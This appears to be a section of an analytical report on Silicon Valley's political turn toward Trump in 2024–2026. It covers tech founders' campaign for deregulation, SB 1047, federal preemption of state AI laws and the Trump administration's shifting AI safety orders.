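Most voters in Silicon Valley did not follow the billionaires who backed Trump. According to Fortune (2025), Santa Clara County, which contains most of the Valley, swung 8 percentage points toward Trump in 2024, the same as California as a whole, and nearly seven in ten county voters still voted against him. Markoff and Siegel (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s shift from blue to red is a mirage*, cite the result as proof that the Valley remains "liberal to the core". County figures are an imprecise measure of the industry's politics because most residents do not work in tech. Still, a political shift across the industry should have moved the county more than the rest of the state.

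Hanania wrote in 2023 that tech employees' donations were more Democratic than their bosses', and Ganz still counted tech among the mostly Democratic sectors after the 2024 election. But the Washington Post examined political giving by the 100 richest Americans and found that many tech tycoons backed the Republicans in 2024, having rebelled against the Biden administration's criticism and policing of their industry (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

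"Realignment" may describe some of Silicon Valley's owners, though not Silicon Valley as a whole, and a few owners can have more political influence than a county's voters. Krugman argues that the opinions of a handful of rich men would be unimportant in a healthy democracy but are important in one where wealth buys power. Campaign finance rules help illustrate his point. In 2024 an individual could give a presidential candidate at most $3,300 per election, while gifts to super PACs had no limit. Matching Andreessen's $4.5 million would have taken more than 1,300 employees each giving the maximum. Musk also owned a social network on which much of the campaign took place.

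### How long the alliance lasted

The most famous partnership, between Trump and Musk, broke down within five months of the inauguration. Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025 and then attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill as a "disgusting abomination". NPR's *Trump threatens to cut Musk contracts as feud quickly escalates* (2025) quotes a post of 5 June in which Trump wrote that he had asked Musk to leave and that Musk "just went CRAZY" over losing government support for electric cars. Trump also proposed saving billions by ending Musk's government contracts. Platformer's *The bro-ligarchy blows up* recounts that Musk suggested, without evidence, that Trump was behind the delay in releasing the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The feud was over a budget, car subsidies and contracts, not the managerial class. The two men appeared together in public again that September.

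Some less famous supporters gave up on Trump altogether. The founder who spoke to Reboot had liked the idea of an administration that "can think like we think". By June 2025 he was talking about "the sheer stupidity that took over", and he compared the experience to investing in a company that turned out like the one run by Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive convicted of fraud. In another Noahpinion essay, Smith argued that the tech right was making little headway because neither the public nor Trump's loyalists shared its goals.

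That view was too pessimistic about crypto. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase in February 2025, a few weeks after Coinbase bought García Martínez's company. Sacks became the White House adviser on crypto and AI. Supporters who had asked for specific policies got more from Trump than those who had hoped he would govern like a founder, which gives some support to the economic explanation.

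By December 2026 the Democrats were about to take control of the Senate, and senators had just questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, under oath. In *Will Democrats bail out the billionaires?*, Duran (2026), a fierce critic of the tech right, doubts that the party will stay hostile to the tech industry. He notes that relatives and former staff of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, work at AI companies and Nvidia, and he accuses California's governor, Gavin Newsom, of a "cynical sellout pitch" to executives who had backed Trump. If those executives return to the Democrats now that the party is winning, the wish to support the likely winner, which Smith mentioned, will explain their choice in 2024 better than any quarrel with managers.

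## Deregulation, preemption and hostility to AI safety

### What García Martínez said about AI

García Martínez has talked about AI on several podcasts, but no statement of his on deregulation, federal preemption or any AI bill has come to light. His known comments are mostly about AI as an idea. In 2023 The Cognitive Revolution, an interview show hosted by the AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz, shared a half-hour *Moment of Zen* discussion called "The AI Moment", in which García Martínez and his co-hosts spoke with two founders, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit and Flo Crivello of Teamflow. The chapter notes in The Cognitive Revolution's *Empathy for AIs* mention his scepticism about transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of human biology (about a minute), and about bounties, one-off payments for finished pieces of work (about three minutes). His scepticism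 about bounties may seem surprising in a critic of the managerial class, since a company that paid by the task would need few managers. The notes don't give his reasons, and none of the chapters is about regulation.

He also joined Masad, Erik Torenberg and Dan Romero to discuss effective altruism and "AI doomerism", according to the description of Turpentine's episode *Disenfranchised men, AI Doomerism, and the Problems with Effective Altruism*. The title suggests the group was critical of people who fear AI, though it doesn't show what each of them said.

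Other episodes are easy to credit to him by mistake because the audio service Mofibo puts his name on dozens of them. One, Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, lists only Torenberg, Romero, Labenz and two anonymous founders of the e/acc movement as speakers. Another, Moment of Zen's *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), records a conversation between the two men in the title. Brian Chau, who came on the show to discuss why ChatGPT was "so woke", later ran a group that opposed AI safety legislation. García Martínez's listeners heard a good deal of hostility to AI safety, much of it from guests.

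The policies described below are therefore other people's, not García Martínez's. His argument about founders and managers may support some of them, but applying it to regulators or AI safety staff is an inference, and no source was found in which he makes it himself.

### Deregulation and Little Tech

Andreessen Horowitz made the tech right's most developed case for deregulation. Its founders published *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July 2024, eleven days before they explained their support for Trump. They argued that American power depends on new technology companies, and that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to those companies. Complying with a rule can cost a startup almost as much as it costs Google, but Google can afford it. Large companies therefore have a reason to lobby for regulation that keeps competitors out. On AI, the firm wants the government to punish harmful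 uses and leave developers free to build models as they like.

In December 2024, Marc Andreessen told The Free Press that Biden administration officials had advised him and Ben Horowitz at a White House meeting that May not to bother funding AI startups, because the government planned to work with two or three large companies and control them tightly. He said that when he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public, an official replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. The Transnational Institute recounts that Andreessen had supported Democrats for years under an understanding between the party and tech executives that he calls "the Deal". He says the meeting helped persuade him that the Deal was over.

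Nobody has published a record of the meeting, and Andreessen told the story after the election, in which he had supported the winner. Some of Biden's public policy was friendlier to startups than the officials Andreessen describes. Two months after the meeting, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which startups rely on heavily. Officials may have spoken loosely, or Andreessen may have mistaken a prediction about the market for a plan.

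Biden's main AI measure, an executive order of October 2023, required companies to disclose details of their internal safety testing, but only for the largest training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*. A month later, JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". So Andreessen and Horowitz quickly got what they had asked for. But the order had placed few duties on startups, and its repeal mainly relieved large developers.

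The main weakness of the Little Tech argument as it applies to AI safety is that lawmakers can exempt small companies, and often do. Andreessen also has interests in large companies. He has long sat on Meta's board, and his firm has invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

The suspicion that large companies want rules for selfish reasons is harder to dismiss. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. David Sacks later said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied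 that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both sides can be right. Anthropic can afford tests that a new competitor could not, which is a reason to look closely at who a rule covers but doesn't show that testing is useless.

Deregulation is the policy that best fits García Martínez's argument. Regulation limits what owners can do with their companies and makes them hire compliance staff, whose advice even a founder with full control can't safely ignore. The managers in García Martínez's argument worked inside companies and in the press, but James Burnham, from whom the argument came, also counted the heads of government bureaus as managers, so extending it to regulators is consistent with his original version.

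Even so, founders disliked regulation long before they came into conflict with their managers. American Affairs cites a 2017 survey by Greg Ferenstein, David Broockman and Neil Malhotra in which only 24 percent of tech elites said they wanted a hands-off government, against 44 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. The question was about government in general, and most of those surveyed were happy to pay taxes for social programmes. But the researchers found them much more hostile to regulating business than other Democrats. They held that view while they were still voting for Hillary Clinton, so the later conflict can't have caused it.

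### Hostility to AI safety

Some of the tech right go further and regard AI safety itself as harmful. The best-known statement of this view is Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023. He argued that AI will save lives, for example through better medicine, so slowing it down will cost lives, and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He also listed ideas he considered enemies of progress, including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". The last two are the names of departments at many technology companies. 404 Media, a technology news site, found most of the essay a tame restatement of libertarianism, but it still attracts attention. Fortune (2026) calls it perhaps the best expression of a techno-optimism now on the rise, and on 1 January 2026 his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben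 Horowitz*, a podcast in which the firm's two founders answer listeners' questions about the essay.

The argument about lost lives is valid only if delay has no benefits. Suppose AI would save a million people a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths. Since there are about eight billion people, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it cut the probability that AI kills everyone by more than one in 8,000. Safety researchers think the danger is far larger than that, because developers can't yet reliably tell what a new model can do or what goals it has picked up in training. An accelerationist can accept the arithmetic and answer that a delay would not reduce the risk, either because China would carry on or because people learn to make AI safe only by building it. The disagreement is about whether slowing down helps, which accusations of murder don't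 settle.

The first big legislative fight over these ideas took place in California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Developers could also have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and their model caused a catastrophe. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, noted that the bill set off a wider argument about what states, rather than the federal government, should do about AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

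Although the bill exempted startups, the open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* warned that it would discourage small businesses by stifling open-source AI. Few startups train models costing $100 million, but many build on models that Meta and others give away, and Meta might stop giving them away if it could be sued for what strangers did with them. This is a much better argument than the manifesto's. Supporters thought Wiener had already taken such worries into account. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished working on safety at OpenAI, backed the bill although OpenAI opposed it. His *In Support of SB 1047* said that Wiener had revised the bill after consulting "pretty much every faction of the AI community".

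SB 1047 divided founders as well as salaried professionals, which would not be expected if the fight over it had been a revolt of founders against managers. Andreessen opposed the bill and Musk supported it, and two of the most famous researchers in the field, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, also disagreed about it, according to Fortune (2024). Its other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, describes as politically influential. Its opponents included the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Jay Obernolte, as Chau noted in his newsletter, From the New World.

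Musk is an especially awkward case, because García Martínez built his argument around him. On 26 August 2024, six weeks after endorsing Trump, Musk posted that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He said he had favoured regulating AI for over 20 years, just as governments regulate any product that might endanger the public. The bill would have covered his own company, xAI, but also OpenAI, which he was suing, so his motives may have been mixed. By May 2026 he was apparently less keen on regulation. According to X-Risk Daily's *Trump abruptly cancels AI safety executive order* (2026), he was one of three people who talked Trump out of signing an order on AI safety that month. Musk had won his fight with Twitter's staff before he took either position, so that fight can't explain why he changed his mind.

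The argument that AI safety is the work of a managerial class which founders are trying to overthrow is also hard to reconcile with the claim that rich founders are funding it. In another From the New World essay, Chau attacks the safety movement for its heavy backing from billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic.

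The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are a weaker example than they first appear, because salaried staff defended a founder against the board. The company's non-profit board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder. Three of the four directors who removed him had not founded the company, and some of the directors had links to effective altruism. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and he was back within days.

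A defender of the argument might still point to safety teams inside AI companies. Like the moderators Musk fired from Twitter, these teams can delay a product that a founder wants to release. Andreessen has come closest to making the connection. He listed Burnham among the thinkers at the end of the manifesto, and in *Why AI Will Save the World* he wrote that people paid to promote fear of AI probably have selfish motives. The policy analyst Dean Ball made a more careful version of the complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, where he worried that lawmakers would keep adding disclosure forms and impact assessments, which "bureaucracies eat for breakfast". But Ball was objecting to paperwork, and a company could test its models for dangerous abilities with a handful of engineers who answer to the founder.

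### Federal preemption

After Newsom's veto, the tech right turned to stopping states from regulating AI at all. Advocates of preemption point out that an AI model is usually the same product in every state. If each state sets its own rules, they argue, a developer must either comply with all fifty sets or follow the strictest everywhere, which would let California make policy for the whole country. They add that startups, unlike large companies, can't afford the lawyers needed to comply, and that the resulting delay would help China.

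These are reasons to have one national law. The strongest objection to preemption is that Congress has not passed such a law, so blocking state laws would leave most AI risks with no specific regulation. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium wanted to block state laws first and settle the federal rules later.

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband money, then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost, so the margin exaggerates the opposition.

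Conservatives did as much as Democrats to defeat the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing it, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill in the House, said she would have voted no if she had known the moratorium was in it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against the moratorium on his podcast. Walter Russell Mead writes in an essay for the Hudson Institute that Bannon puts Silicon Valley's billionaires in the same ruling elite as Wall Street financiers and Washington's donors.

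Bannon, like García Martínez, thinks an arrogant elite has taken control of American institutions and that someone should overthrow it. García Martínez thinks the elite is the managers and Musk is leading the revolt, while Bannon considers Musk part of the elite. Their shared dislike of credentialed professionals therefore doesn't determine whether someone should support preemption, and neither does García Martínez's argument. A founder who resents bureaucrats has no obvious reason to prefer one federal agency to fifty state ones, and may well prefer states, because a company can threaten to leave California, as Musk's did. The argument supports preemption only when it amounts to deregulation because nothing replaces the state laws.

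In December 2025 Trump tried again without Congress, signing an executive order that used federal funding and enforcement against state AI laws, as the Center for AI Safety's *Trump’s preemption executive order* explains. The order set up a Justice Department group to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states could keep enforcing theirs until a court stopped them. California had already passed a milder successor to SB 1047, and New York enacted its own safety law later that month.

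The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* argues that the order offered no coherent federal framework to replace state laws and left companies free to claim that compliance was optional. Companies with large legal teams can benefit most from that uncertainty. If so, the order helped the companies that already dominate the market and brought Little Tech few benefits.

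The administration kept up the pressure in 2026, pushing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, according to reporting cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But the same article reported that the White House was considering government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. One reason was the approaching election. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* says that by March, Trump was accepting some regulation on the subjects that most worried the public. Another was Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, which Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, treats as the background to the White House's plans.

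Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May 2026 but cancelled a few hours before the ceremony. X-Risk Daily reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, had intervened. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The draft covered only cybersecurity, but some in the industry feared it would lead to more regulation, according to Nonzero, a newsletter. By early June Trump had signed an AI order after all. Transformer wrote that it "crushed the dreams of regulation opponents", and argued that any government will have to treat sufficiently capable models as a security matter. Amodei wanted the order to go further and make testing mandatory.

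These weeks show how much influence the founders had gained by supporting Trump. Three of them could get a signing ceremony cancelled at a few hours' notice, but they couldn't stop the policy from returning to Trump within a month. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* had argued that Big Tech was "in the driver's seat" of Trump's coalition while social conservatives were being duped. That account fits the December order but does not fit June's events well.

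Opponents and supporters of AI regulation both spent heavily on the November midterms. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI regulation and started with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour safety rules.
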